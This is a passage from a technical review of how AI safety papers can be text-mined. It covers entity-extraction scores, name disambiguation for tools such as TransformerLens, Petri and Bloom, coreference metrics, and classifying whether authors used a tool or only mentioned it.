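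Otto and colleagues then compared two fine-tuned programs with three prompted language models. Both fine-tuned programs use SciBERT and were trained on 80 of the papers. HGERE finds entities and relations together, while PL-Marker finds the entities first. Each prompt contained instructions, label definitions and a few labelled examples. The scores are F1 on ten test papers.

| Program | Entities, exact | Entities, partial | Relations |
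|---|---|---|---|
| HGERE (fine-tuned) | 80.6 | 85.8 | 54.0 |
| PL-Marker (fine-tuned) | 72.6 | 77.7 | 41.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (prompted) | 44.4 | 59.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (prompted) | 42.0 | 56.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (prompted) | 40.5 | 55.0 | 6.4 |

The gap in entity scores between HGERE and the best language model is 36 points with exact matching and 27 with partial matching. So about a quarter of the 36-point gap comes from marking slightly different words, such as including "dataset" after a dataset's name. These errors hardly matter when counting papers, because a later clean-up step can remove the extra word.

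The language models also seem to have applied the annotators' conventions poorly. With no examples, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 19 on entities in the papers that the team used for tuning, even though the prompt defined every label. Adding ten labelled examples chosen to resemble the sentence being labelled raised the score to 41.

The relation scores are so low partly because of how the test worked. The program asked the language model about every ordered pair of entities separately, so a sentence with five entities led to 20 questions. Most pairs have no relation, and every mistaken "yes" adds a false one. When the model missed an entity in the first step, it also missed all of that entity's relations. The prompted model was also much slower, taking twelve and a half hours on the ten test papers, compared with four minutes for the fine-tuned program on the same computer.

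### How far to trust a score

Human agreement limits what these scores can mean. According to the documentation for GATE, a text-analysis toolkit, it is a ceiling for computer performance, because a program is unlikely to get an answer "right" if two people can't agree what it is.

In the original GSAP-NER, one annotator's labels for methods score 47 against another's. A program that copied the first annotator perfectly would score 100 on papers she had labelled and 47 on papers the second had labelled. If a published score is well above human agreement, the program has probably learned the habits of the people who labelled the test papers, which is of little use to anyone who defines "method" differently.

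HGERE agrees with human annotators almost as well as they agree with each other. It scored 80.6 for entities, compared with 82 between people, although the two figures average the types differently. For relations with exact words, it scored 54.0 and people 58.1. The earlier program that came with GSAP-NER was also close to human agreement on individual types, scoring 81 for datasets and 71 for models, compared with 84 and 72 between people. This test might not be able to show further improvement, because much of the remaining error comes from disagreement among the annotators.

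HGERE's overall score is also a poor guide to how well it finds methods, because it pools all mentions, including citation markers, which are easy to spot and made up 13% of the labels in GSAP-NER. Anyone who wants to count methods would need the score for methods alone and a measure of how well people agreed when labelling them.

### Does fine-tuning still win?

Other direct comparisons favour fine-tuning. Bao and colleagues report that their fine-tuned system reached an F1 score of 70.6 on SciERC with exact matching, while SciBERT reached 67.6. GPT-4 scored 25.8 when prompted, or 31.0 with carefully chosen examples and a filter that suggested likely types. On SciER, Zhang and colleagues found that the best fine-tuned system scored 61.1 for entities and relations together, compared with 41.2 for the best prompted language model.

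Training on the corpus's own labels matters more on these tests than model size. The system that scored 70.6 is a fine-tuned language model with 11 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as SciBERT, but it beat SciBERT by only three points. SciBERT was still the strongest of the models that *SciLaD* (2025) compared on SciERC.

Researchers still choose fine-tuned taggers for large jobs. *Exploring the relationship between team institutional composition and novelty in academic papers* (2026) used one based on SciBERT to extract 151,018 methods, datasets, tools and metrics from 14,812 conference papers. Verma and colleagues used current language models to judge whether sentences made claims, but found the entities in those sentences with taggers trained on GSAP-NER.

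However, GPT-4, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the 36-point gap on GSAP-ERE may no longer hold. Studies with newer models report much better results, but they only check whether the model listed the right items for a paper and don't ask it to mark every mention.

*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), the most informative of these, used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 Codex to extract benchmarks, training datasets and other details from 152 papers about AI models for satellite images and maps. Five people then checked the results for 37 of the papers. Their judgments agreed with the extraction 89.3% of the time, and with one another's 85.4% of the time. The checkers could see the extracted answers, and a wrong entry is easier to notice than a missing one, so the higher figure doesn't show that the extraction is better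 than a person. The 89.3% also reflects some human help, because one of the authors had compared flagged disagreements between two runs with the papers.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pipeline in *Paper2Data* (2026) found 92.6% of the main datasets in a set of urban-research papers, and 88.9% when less central datasets were included. A language model judged the matches, and the matching was lenient, since several extracted records could together count as one dataset. These figures measure recall, so they don't show how many false datasets the pipeline also extracted.

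*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) is one of the few recent studies to report results for methods. On ten papers, its pipeline had 98.7% precision and 86.2% recall for methods. Most errors involved variants of a method, where the pipeline had changed some names to a standard form but left others from the same table unchanged. For datasets, precision was 100% but recall was only 62.1%, mainly because the pipeline rejected results that didn't seem comparable with others. Before that check, recall was 96.1% but precision was lower.

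Those methods were easier to find than most because they were competing systems listed by name in a results table. A technique such as activation patching usually appears in running text and may never have its own table row. Ten papers is also a very small sample.

Fine-tuned models did better at marking exact words in published comparisons, but those comparisons used old language models. Counting shared benchmarks requires only a correct list of the benchmarks in each paper, and a current language model reading the whole paper looks like the better starting point for that task. It is still unclear which approach is better for finding methods, and a fair test would run both on the same hand-labelled AI safety papers.

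### Names that were not in the training data

As with software, a tagger that has memorised popular dataset names, such as "GLUE", can score well if the test papers mention the same datasets as the training papers. A young field like AI safety produces many new names, which the tagger has to recognise from context. For example, the words after "we evaluate on" are often the name of a dataset.

Popular names can appear in both the training and test sets of GSAP-ERE, even though the two sets contain different papers. Half of the corpus comes from the pages of widely downloaded models, so names such as BERT, a language model, probably recur throughout. A program trained on the corpus would have to find recent safety benchmarks from context alone.

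How the task is posed can affect how well a program finds dataset names that were absent from its training data. According to Macalaba and colleagues, Younes and Scherp (2023) found that question answering handled such names better than tagging did. A question-answering program receives a passage with a question such as "Which datasets does this passage mention?" and picks out the words that answer it. It may do better because the question describes what to look for, so the program depends less on names it has memorised.

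Macalaba and colleagues took a different approach, using a language model to produce training data for a new field. They already had a small program that found datasets in research papers, and they wanted it to work on documents about refugees and conflict. The process had four steps:

1. The small program searched unlabelled documents and kept every candidate to which it gave a score of at least 0.15, a deliberately low bar that lets in many false hits.
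2. GPT-4o read each candidate in context, rejected those that weren't datasets and corrected the boundaries of the rest. It accepted a food-security monitoring survey, for example, but rejected the "Annual Mindanao Displacement Dashboard" because a dashboard only presents data.
3. The team generated artificial examples of rare and confusing cases.
4. They fine-tuned the small program on the combined examples, after which it could run cheaply without GPT-4o.

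The result had a precision of 74.1% and a recall of 70.5% on 1,706 human-labelled passages. In passages that mention at least one dataset, precision was 89.5%. The difference comes from false hits in passages that mention none, the same problem that makes tests of software extraction look too good.

One weakness is that GPT-4o received only what the small program had found. If the program consistently missed some kind of name, only the artificial examples could supply it. In AI safety, the missing names would probably be the newest ones, so it would be safer to have a language model read some complete papers as well.

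Verma and colleagues provide some support for training on labels from language models. They had Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.2 vote on which sentences in 50 papers made a claim. Small programs trained on the majority votes did better than those trained on a few hundred human labels. People agreed well on which sentences made a claim, which may be part of why this worked. Finding names is a different task, and labels from a language model would not settle what counts as a method.

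### Dictionary matching for method names

Once a method's name is on a list, a program can search every paper for it. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this search as a second pass in a study of papers from the main conference on language processing between 1979 and 2020.

Wang and colleagues avoided much of the vagueness of "method" by counting only algorithms with specific names, such as support vector machines, and excluding software, datasets and metrics. For an earlier study, Wang and Zhang had labelled the algorithms in papers up to 2015 by hand. Wang and colleagues trained a tagger on those labels and ran it on 2,793 papers from 2016 to 2020. They removed the candidates it found in only one sentence and had people review the remaining 13,711. Two annotators labelled the same tenth of these and agreed with a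 kappa of 0.76.

The tagger had an F1 of 0.96 on its test sentences, but the reviewers accepted only 1,988 of the 13,711 candidates, about 15%. The gap probably arose because the training and test data consisted of sentences that mention algorithms. In the new papers, the tagger marked an algorithm in an implausible 64% of sentences. The share of correct mentions was probably higher than 15%, since real algorithms tend to recur more often than false candidates, but a count based on the unreviewed output would have been useless.

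Wang and colleagues then combined the accepted names with the older ones, grouped the variants and searched all the papers again. This second search finds algorithms that the tagger missed. If the tagger recognised "conditional random field" in one paper but overlooked it in another, the search finds it in both. Wang and colleagues don't report how many papers this added.

A fixed list also helps in studying change over time. The same search applies to every year, so a name can't appear to spread merely because the tagger works better on recent papers. But the list has to include recent names, or the search will miss the newest methods.

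Abbreviations are the main source of false matches. "BP" can mean back-propagation or belief propagation, and "EM" can be an algorithm or a label in a formula. When an abbreviation appeared without its full name, Wang and colleagues checked the paper by hand if more than two sentences used it, and otherwise ignored the abbreviation. This avoids many errors but misses papers that mention an algorithm only briefly and by its initials, which matters when counting how many papers share a method.

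Dropping candidates that appeared in only one sentence removed 16,108 strings, more than half of the total. This does little harm to a list of shared methods, because a name that occurs once in the whole collection can't be shared. But using the shortened list to estimate what proportion of all methods are popular would be a mistake, since most of the rare ones are gone.

AI safety would be a difficult field for this technique because many of its methods have ordinary names. *Debate* is a proposal to have AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, but "debate" also appears in papers about policy disputes. "Steering" and "probing" are ambiguous in the same way. "SAE" usually means sparse autoencoder in research on the internals of language models, but in papers on self-driving cars it means the engineering body that defines levels of automation. A plain search would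 be reliable for "activation patching" and "TruthfulQA". For the ambiguous names, a language model or a person would have to read each sentence the search found.

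## Deciding when two names mean the same thing

After a program extracts names from AI safety papers, it has to work out which of them refer to the same thing. This step, called disambiguation, can go wrong in two ways. One is *splitting*, where the program treats one entity as several. If it counts "TransformerLens" and "Transformer Lens" separately, each name covers only some of the papers that mention the library, so the library looks less widely shared than it is. The opposite error is *merging*. Bloom is a tool for testing AI models, while a Bloom filter is a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. If the program treats them as the same thing, unrelated papers appear to share a tool.

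Programs score very well at grouping together the different spellings of a software name. But the main test contains almost no names with two meanings, and several AI safety tools have names like that.

### How programs group names

Most systems first normalise each name by putting it in lower case and removing spaces and punctuation, so "Transformer Lens" and "transformer-lens" both become "transformerlens". Some also replace an abbreviation with its full form if a paper gives both.

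The next step measures how similar the remaining names are. One common method, Ratcliff/Obershelp, finds the longest run of characters that two names share, then finds further shared runs on either side of it. The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both names. "Inspect" has 7 characters and "Inspect AI" has 10, including the space. They share 7, so the score is 14/17, or 0.82.

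Alkan, Grezes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Lexical and Contextual Coreference Resolution Systems Degrade Differently under Mention Noise?*, linked two names if they scored at least 0.83, the threshold that worked best on their training data. Applied to names from AI papers, the same rule makes mistakes in both directions:

| Pair | Score | Same entity? | Linked at 0.83? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, Transformer Lens | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
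| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | No | Yes |
| Inspect, Inspect AI | 0.82 | Yes | No |
| TransformerLens, EasyTransformer (its old name) | 0.73 | Yes | No |

Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the two language models look more alike than the old and new names of one library.

Context can help match names when spelling is not enough. A language model can turn a passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each mention, Alkan and colleagues made one vector from the name and another from up to ten sentences that mention software in the same paper, then combined them as 0.6 × name + 0.4 × paper. They compared two mentions by the cosine of the angle between their combined vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

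With these weights, this probably wouldn't separate Bloom the testing tool from a Bloom filter, though in principle it could. If two papers use the same name but have unrelated subjects, so that their paper vectors are at right angles to each other and to the name's vector, the cosine is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.69. That is a distance of 0.31, and the program groups mentions that are closer than 0.4.

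Finally, a clustering rule turns linked pairs into groups. The simplest rule puts two names in the same group if any chain of links connects them, which can join names that aren't very similar. For example, "Llama 2" and "Llama 3.1" score only 0.75, but both are close enough to "Llama 3" to link to it, so the rule puts all three language models in one group. Other rules reduce this chaining by using the average distance between groups, or by requiring each group to have a dense centre.

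### What happened to 1.12 million names

CZ Software Mentions shows how much of this work a large collection needs. In the 2.4 million PubMed Central papers that are free for commercial use, the recogniser extracted MATLAB under more than 200 different strings and BLAST under more than 500. Istrate and colleagues grouped the strings in five steps:

1. They took package names from three public catalogues and paired each with longer strings that contained it, such as "limma" and "R package limma". These pairs got a confidence of 0.99.
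2. They looked up every string in SciCrunch, a registry of research tools that lists alternative names. These pairs got a confidence of 1.
3. They scored all other pairs with Jaro-Winkler, a similarity formula that gives extra credit for a shared beginning, and kept only those at 0.97 or above.
4. They divided the resulting network into its separate connected parts and ran a density-based clustering program, DBSCAN, on each.
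5. They named each cluster after its most frequent string.

Most of the 1.12 million strings were never assigned to a cluster, although *The software space of science* describes them as mapped to 97,600 pieces of software and the abstract of the original paper gives the same impression.

| Outcome | Strings | Share of strings | Share of paper–software links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped into 97,600 entities | 323,561 | 29% | 78% |
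| Had similar strings, but no cluster | 404,493 | 36% | 13% |
| Had no usable similar strings | 393,057 | 35% | 9% |

The real reduction was therefore about three strings to one entity, not eleven to one. Istrate and colleagues suspect that many of the strings in the last row are noise. But a real package would also have no similar strings if everyone spelled its name the same way, and this is most likely for new or rarely used tools. Keeping only the 97,600 entities could exclude these tools.

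Curators judged 5,884 pairs of strings to test the clusters. The best settings had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.56, so the program rarely grouped names that meant different things, but it failed to group 44% of the pairs that belonged together.

Even these figures may overstate the program's accuracy, because Istrate and colleagues chose the settings using the same pairs. Those pairs came from an early version of the program, so if that version never connected a tool's old and new names, the omission wouldn't count as a mistake in the test. The curators also accepted a tool and one of its versions as a correct match, and such matches make up about a quarter of the pairs they approved. The program then searched for a repository under each cluster's name, so a badly named cluster could add to the wrong links that auditors later found.

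### The SOMD 2026 competition

In *SOMD 2026*, a competition from the German research-data consortium NFDI4DS, teams had to group mentions that referred to the same software. The first task used mentions that people had labelled. The second used mentions that a program had extracted, and the third used a much larger set of extracted mentions, about 220,000.

*Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution* (Matela and Krüger, 2026) describes the best system, which scored 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96 on the three tasks. The system turns each mention into a vector based on its name, its type and related details such as the version. It then compares that vector with the average vector of each known piece of software in the training data. It clusters the mentions that match none of these, and finally joins all mentions with the same normalised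 name.

Alkan and colleagues came second. Their method that combines name and context scored 0.96 on the first two tasks. Their plain string comparison, which ignores context, scored 0.95 on those two tasks and 0.94 on the third. The only other team in their table scored 0.92.

Simple methods did well because the names hardly varied. In the hand-labelled training data, each piece of software had an average of 1.14 spellings. About half of the 733 pieces of software had one mention, and only a fifth appeared in more than one paper.

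Matela and Krüger also observe that each name in the data refers to at most one piece of software. The totals support this: 733 pieces of software with an average of 1.14 spellings each would have about 836 different names if none shared a name, and the data contain 837. Their final step, merging everything with the same name, was therefore safe in the competition. In AI safety papers, it would merge Bloom the tool with anything else whose extracted name was "Bloom".

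### What the score measures

The competition score, CoNLL F1, is the average of three F1 scores, each of which measures the groups differently:

- *MUC* counts links. It asks how many of the links needed to hold the true groups together are present in the program's groups, and vice versa.
- *B³* goes through the mentions one at a time. For each one, it compares the other members of its group with those it should have had.
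- *CEAFe* pairs each of the program's groups with at most one true group and scores the overlap. A tool with one mention counts as much as a tool with 300.

An invented example shows how this can inflate a program's scores. Suppose a set of papers mentions TransformerLens eight times, six times under its current name and twice as EasyTransformer, and mentions four other tools once each. The program puts the old name in a separate group, so it gets the only difficult decision wrong. It still scores 0.92 on MUC, 0.86 on B³ and 0.88 on CEAFe, for an average of 0.89. The average is this high largely because the program gets credit for not grouping the four tools mentioned once. Without those four mentions, B³ drops to 0.77, CEAFe to 0.57 and the average to 0.75.

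The lower number matters more for a study of shared tools, because a tool mentioned only once can't be shared between papers. If the SOMD 2026 scores include such tools, they probably overstate performance on shared ones.

Clean input also raises scores. Cattan, Eirew and colleagues (2021), in *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution*, tested a program that grouped mentions of the same event in news stories. It scored 81.0 out of 100 under the usual rules and 71.1 when events with only one mention were left out. It scored 54.4 when it also had to find the mentions itself, and 48.6 when it had to deal with similar events in the same pool of articles. A useless program that put every mention in its own group scored 38.8 under the usual rules and zero when events with only one mention were left out.

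News events are harder to group than software, since reporters describe the same event in very different words. In SOMD 2026, switching from hand-labelled to extracted mentions made almost no difference. But the extracted mentions in the training data looked much like the hand-labelled ones, with similar numbers of mentions and names. Extraction from AI safety papers would probably be much messier.

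Alkan and colleagues therefore added errors to the mentions on purpose. In one experiment they gave names the wrong boundaries, such as "MATLAB for" instead of "MATLAB". In another they replaced the name with a different program's name, such as NumPy.

| Damage | String comparison | Name and context vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Wrong boundaries in 25% of mentions | 0.65 | 0.80 |
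| Wrong boundaries in all mentions | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Wrong name in 25% of mentions | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Wrong name in all mentions | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Vectors cope better with wrong boundaries because a language model gives "MATLAB for" and "MATLAB" nearly the same vector, whereas the two strings score only 0.75 on string similarity. Alkan and colleagues conclude that string comparison copes better with wrong names, because its score falls by 0.52, compared with 0.63 for vectors. That is a poor reason to choose string comparison, since vectors scored higher at every level of damage, even though string comparison had the advantage of a new best threshold each time.

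The scores on undamaged data are much lower than in the competition. Alkan and colleagues attribute this to using the training data, but they chose the string threshold on that same data, so the gap remains puzzling. The drops in score caused by damage are more informative than the scores themselves. The experiment left out the most common fault in the audited datasets, which is extracted strings that don't name software.

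### Four AI safety names

Both kinds of error occur with the tools that AI safety researchers use. In the table, "plain matching" means searching for the tool's usual name as a whole word, ignoring capitalization.

| Tool | Other names for it | Other meanings | Plain matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Inspect AI, inspect-ai | A common verb | Overcounts heavily |
| Petri | Inspect Petri | Petri dish, Petri net | Overcounts somewhat |
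| Bloom | Petri Bloom | A language model, a taxonomy, a filter | Overcounts |
| TransformerLens | EasyTransformer | None likely | Undercounts older papers |

The UK AI Security Institute's tool *Inspect* appears as "Inspect" on its home page, "Inspect AI" in its suggested citation and "inspect-ai" as the package to install. Searching for "inspect" would also return papers that only use the word as a verb, as in "we inspect the data". Searching only for the two longer names would be much more precise, but it would miss papers that call the tool just "Inspect".

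Anthropic released Petri, a set of automated tests, in October 2025. One AI model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested, and another scores the transcripts. A search for "Petri" would also count mentions of Petri dishes and Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run in parallel. Petri dishes should be rare in AI safety papers, but Petri nets could appear in papers about verifying automated systems, so the size of the overcount depends on whether the corpus includes those papers. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and it is now called Inspect Petri. A program that accepts only exact names would count Petri and Inspect Petri as two different tools.

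Of these names, Bloom has the most other meanings. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that generates many test scenarios for one chosen behaviour, such as flattering a user's delusions. BLOOM is also a language model from 2022, and lower-casing removes the capital letters that would help distinguish them. Some researchers design test questions using Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme for classifying educational goals. Meridian Labs now distributes the testing tool as *Petri Bloom*, which plain matching would count under both Petri and Bloom.

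TransformerLens has the opposite problem because it used to be called EasyTransformer, according to its *Getting Started* page. A search for the current name would miss papers from before the change, so use of the library would seem to start later and rise more steeply than it did. Comparing the strings wouldn't connect the two names, and comparing the surrounding text might not either, because rival libraries for the same work appear in very similar sentences. The dependable solution is a list of former names, which someone has to compile from each project's own pages.

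Release dates offer an easy way to check for false matches. Bloom came out in December 2025, so any match to the tool in an earlier paper is wrong. If a program finds "Bloom" in 2% of AI safety papers from 2024, roughly 2% of later papers may contain false matches too. This estimate would be too low if another meaning of "Bloom" became more common, but the check would still reveal a serious problem before anyone mistook false matches for a trend.

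### Levels of identity

Even when a program has grouped the names correctly, two papers that name the same tool may have used it differently. How much the papers share depends on the level at which someone compares them.

The broadest level is the *project*. Petri is one project even though it has had three major versions and a change of owner. Most extraction studies count at this level because the name alone is usually enough to identify the project.

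The same software name can refer to versions that produce different results. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that earlier versions of the library adjusted a language model's weights by default when loading it, merging some and centring others, to make the model's internal calculations easier to study. Version 3.0 leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the adjustment. Two researchers could therefore load the same model with different versions of TransformerLens and see different internal values. This wouldn't matter for some experiments, but it could make a comparison of the sizes of those values misleading.

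Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 starting scenarios, for a total of 181, and rewrote some of the old ones to look more realistic. Anthropic warns that a model's absolute score depends on what proportion of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour in question, and calls that proportion largely arbitrary. Scores from different versions of Petri are therefore not directly comparable.

Researchers may also use only a subset of a tool's tests. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* page lists more than 170 scenarios and 38 scoring categories, and users can choose among them or write their own. One group might run only the scenarios about flattery while another tests for sabotage with scenarios it wrote itself. Both would correctly report using Petri, but they might share no tests. Bloom's tests can vary even more, because it generates scenarios from a settings file that each user writes. Gupta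 and colleagues tell users always to cite that file with their results.

The last level is the *implementation*, the code and models that carry out a procedure. Before version 3.0, TransformerLens contained its own rewritten version of each language model, and Larson says any difference from the original was a potential source of bugs. Version 3.0 runs the original code instead. With Bloom, the implementation includes the AI model that conducts the conversations. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models they had instructed to behave oddly. For one trait, most conducting models produced a gap of about 6 points on a 10-point scale between the odd model and a normal one, but the gap was 1 point when GPT-5 conducted the same scenarios.

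The same problem affects measurements. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026, recording how each one calculates its results. Several report a "safety score", but they don't measure the same thing:

- In NESSiE, a model is safe if it doesn't reveal information it was told to withhold.
- In CASTLE, the score combines several aspects of safety for a particular user, with equal weights.
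- In MedSafetyBench, it is a weighted measure of how safely a model handles medical requests.

A program that treated "safety score" as one entity would wrongly show three groups sharing a measure when they share only the name. "Attack success rate" also refers to different measures. Some benchmarks count every successful attack on a model, others count each strategy once, and others grade how harmful the result was. The meaning of a refusal rate depends on the requests, since a high rate is good if they are harmful and bad if they are harmless.

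Names can also make measurements look more different than they are. NESSiE has separate scores for safety, helpfulness and achieving both, but all three come from the same pairs of test cases and the same keyword matching. Counting them as three methods would wrongly split one method.

Solanke concludes that the field's main problem is fragmentation. The examples show that some names are misleading, but he acknowledges that he hasn't counted how many in the catalogue are. A list of benchmarks also can't show how researchers divide their attention among them. Only seven of the 195 are in his "Popular" tier, and if most papers used those seven, the field could be quite concentrated.

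### Which level a claim of shared method needs

Counting projects is enough to support the claim that AI safety groups use the same tools, but the claim that they share a method requires evidence that they carried out the same procedure. Two groups that use TransformerLens for unrelated experiments share software but no method. For a benchmark, the same procedure means the same questions and scoring rule, so the version and subset both matter. For a technique such as activation patching, the code can differ as long as the steps are the same.

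Papers often leave out the version and other details needed for the stricter comparison. A practical approach would be to count projects across the whole field, then read a random sample of the papers that share one and record how many also match in version, subset and scoring. If 40% of those papers had run the same tests, the project count would still be useful, but readers would know that papers sharing a project often follow different procedures.

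This strictness can be taken too far, because a shared name can mark a shared reference point even when every group changes the details. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. A researcher who knows Petri can understand such a study by learning what the institute changed, but would have to learn an entirely new test from the beginning. The model solutions Kuhn described worked similarly, because scientists adapted them to new problems instead of repeating them exactly.

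This is a real form of convergence, and project counts are a reasonable way to look for it. It makes research easier to follow and build on, but it doesn't make the results comparable. A rise in the number of papers that mention Petri would therefore not justify putting their scores in one table.

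## Telling use from mention, and finding use that goes unmentioned

A program that finds and groups names correctly can show which AI safety papers mention Petri, Anthropic's set of automated tests, but not which authors ran it. Authors often name tools they never ran, which makes those tools look more widely shared than they are. Programs can reduce this error by analyzing the sentences around each name. Authors also run tools they never name, so some real sharing goes uncounted, and finding it usually requires looking at their code.

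### Four reasons to name a tool

| What the authors did | Invented sentence |
|---|---|
| Used it | "We ran Petri on four language models and read the transcripts it flagged." |
| Made it | "We release Petri, a tool that tests language models in simulated conversations." |
| Compared their work with it | "Our tool finds twice as many cases of deception as Petri." |
| Only discussed it | "Petri relies on a language model to score transcripts, and that model may be biased." |

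The comparison is the hardest to classify, because the sentence would read the same whether the authors ran Petri themselves or copied the figure from an earlier paper, and only the first counts as use. Results tables in machine-learning papers often mix new and copied figures, sometimes with only a footnote to mark the copied ones.

Papers whose authors made the tool are also worth recording separately. If each group in a field builds a benchmark that nobody else runs, the field is not converging on shared methods, but a count that treats making a tool as using it would still give every benchmark at least one user.

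Discussion causes the most trouble in related-work sections, where authors describe earlier research. Here is an invented example:

Existing benchmarks cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), social bias (BBQ, CrowS-Pairs), toxic text (RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen), harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT), needless refusals (XSTest), dangerous knowledge (WMDP), unethical behaviour in games (MACHIAVELLI) and flattery (SycophancyEval), but none tests whether a model hides its reasoning.

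The paper names twelve existing benchmarks, but the authors test their models only on questions they wrote themselves. As a field grows, authors have more earlier work to list, so the share of papers that mention TruthfulQA could rise for years while the share that use it stays flat.

Skipping related-work sections would remove many of these false uses, but not all, because authors also discuss benchmarks in introductions and appendices, and some papers have no separate related-work section.

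### Labelling the authors' intent

*The software space of science* treats any mention of named software as a sign of use. This is often reasonable for biomedical papers. Of the 3,756 mentions in the biomedical SoMeSci corpus, 2,998 (80%) report use. The share was about 96% in the sample that two people labelled to check their agreement, which left out sentences chosen because they announced new software. But most of that text came from methods sections, where authors describe what they did, so the share would probably be much lower in full AI papers.

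Schindler, Dietze and colleagues sorted the mentions into four types:

- *Allusion* is any mention of a software name, including a fact about the software or a comparison of several programs.
- *Usage* means the software contributed to the study.
- *Creation* means the authors introduce new software.
- *Deposition* means they publish new software and give a licence or a web address for it.

The types form a hierarchy in which usage and creation are kinds of allusion, and deposition is a kind of creation. Annotators chose the most specific type that applied, so a mention labelled only as an allusion shows neither use nor creation. SoMeSci has 321 such mentions, along with 267 creations and 170 depositions.

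Human annotators agreed well on usage, with an F1 of 0.95, and less well on allusions, with an F1 of 0.84, though the sample contained only about ten allusions. The baseline program that the team trained found and correctly labelled 84% of the usage mentions in its test set but only 18% of the 71 allusions. Newer programs should do better than this 2021 baseline, but its results show how a high overall score can hide the error that matters most here. A program that labelled every mention in SoMeSci as usage would be right 80% of the time, yet it would mislabel all twelve mentions in the invented related-work passage.

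*Scientific software citation intent classification using large language models*, from the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, describes three categories: creation, usage and "related", which covers every other reason for a mention. The scheme is simple to apply, but "related" groups a paper that quotes Petri's published results with one that only criticizes the tool. For benchmarks, the relations in GSAP-ERE are more useful because they record which datasets the authors trained or tested a model on.

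SoFAIR classifies software mentions by whether the authors used, created or shared the software. The project's download page, SoFairOA's *software-mentions-models*, has a separate classifier for each label, so a mention can receive more than one. This suits a paper whose authors release a testing tool and also run it on several models. *Monitoring Open Science beyond publications* reports that France's open-science monitor applies the same three labels to papers with at least one author at a French institution.

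The accuracy of these labels is hard to judge. SoFAIR's documentation gives detailed scores for finding names and for telling a programming language from a component, but none for judging use, creation or sharing. CORE's *SoFAIR study paper accepted to JCDL2025* (2025) reports that language models did substantially better than older methods at detecting and classifying mentions, but it gives no figures and doesn't say whether the classification included use.

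SoFAIR's documentation makes a good case for judging intent across a whole article. A sentence such as "Petri flagged twelve transcripts" is ambiguous alone, but an earlier sentence may say that the authors ran the tool. How a program combines sentence labels also matters. Suppose it labels each sentence separately and counts the paper as a user if any sentence is labelled "used". If it wrongly gives that label to 5% of sentences that only discuss a tool, a paper with ten such sentences has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of being wrongly counted as a user. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice they would tend to occur together, which lowers the figure, but papers that discuss a tool at length would still be the most likely to be miscounted.

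A safer approach is to give a language model all of a paper's passages about a tool and ask whether the authors ran it. Also asking for the sentence that supports the answer would make the result easy for a person to check.

### The World Bank's work on data use

Economists at the World Bank have a similar problem with surveys, which many papers cite as background without analysing the data. Macalaba and Solatorio (2026), in *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature*, describe a program that finds datasets and also judges what role each one played. It has three roles:

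- *Primary*: the dataset is the main source of the analysis, as in "We use the 2017–18 Somalia High-Frequency Survey to examine...".
- *Supporting*: the authors use the dataset to check or add to their findings.
- *Background*: the authors mention the dataset only as context or earlier work.

An earlier version used Phi-3, a general-purpose language model that sometimes invented or reworded dataset names. The new version uses GLiNER, a smaller model that marks words already in the text. Macalaba and Solatorio trained it to jointly mark each dataset, find details such as its publisher and year, and assign its role.

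The model first trained on artificial passages that a language model had written about many fields. A language model also assigned the role labels in these passages and gave a short reason for each. The model then trained on a smaller set of better examples, some labelled by people and others checked by a language model.

Macalaba and Solatorio tested the program on three collections: the papers from their earlier study, publications from the Joint Data Center on Forced Displacement, and a broader set of World Bank working papers. They scored its results on each collection at the passage level, which checks each piece of text separately, and at the document level, which combines the results for a whole paper. If a paper names a survey in five passages and the program finds it in three, the program can still get full credit for that survey at the document level.

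| Test set | Precision, passage | Recall, passage | Precision, document | Recall, document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study's papers | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Joint Data Center | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| World Bank working papers | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Document-level recall better indicates how many papers share a dataset. It was higher on all three test sets, though by only one point for the Joint Data Center.

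These scores measure only whether the program found the datasets. Macalaba and Solatorio report no scores for the roles, so the precision of 0.99 doesn't show that the program can tell use from mention. If the language model that supplied the role labels had a consistent bias, such as treating every comparison as use, the smaller model would probably have learned it.

The precision may also be hard to achieve elsewhere. The other World Bank program, for documents about refugees and conflict, had a precision of only 74% on a test that included passages with no datasets. The matching rule here was also fairly lenient. It counts two names as a match if the number of words they share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two, is above 0.5. "2014 Demographic and Health Survey" and "2020 Demographic and Health Survey" are different surveys, but they share four of six words and would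 match with a score of 0.67.

Extraction from AI safety papers would also need to keep the tables. Macalaba and Solatorio removed them to avoid false hits, but a results table is often the clearest evidence that authors ran a benchmark.

### Software that papers leave out

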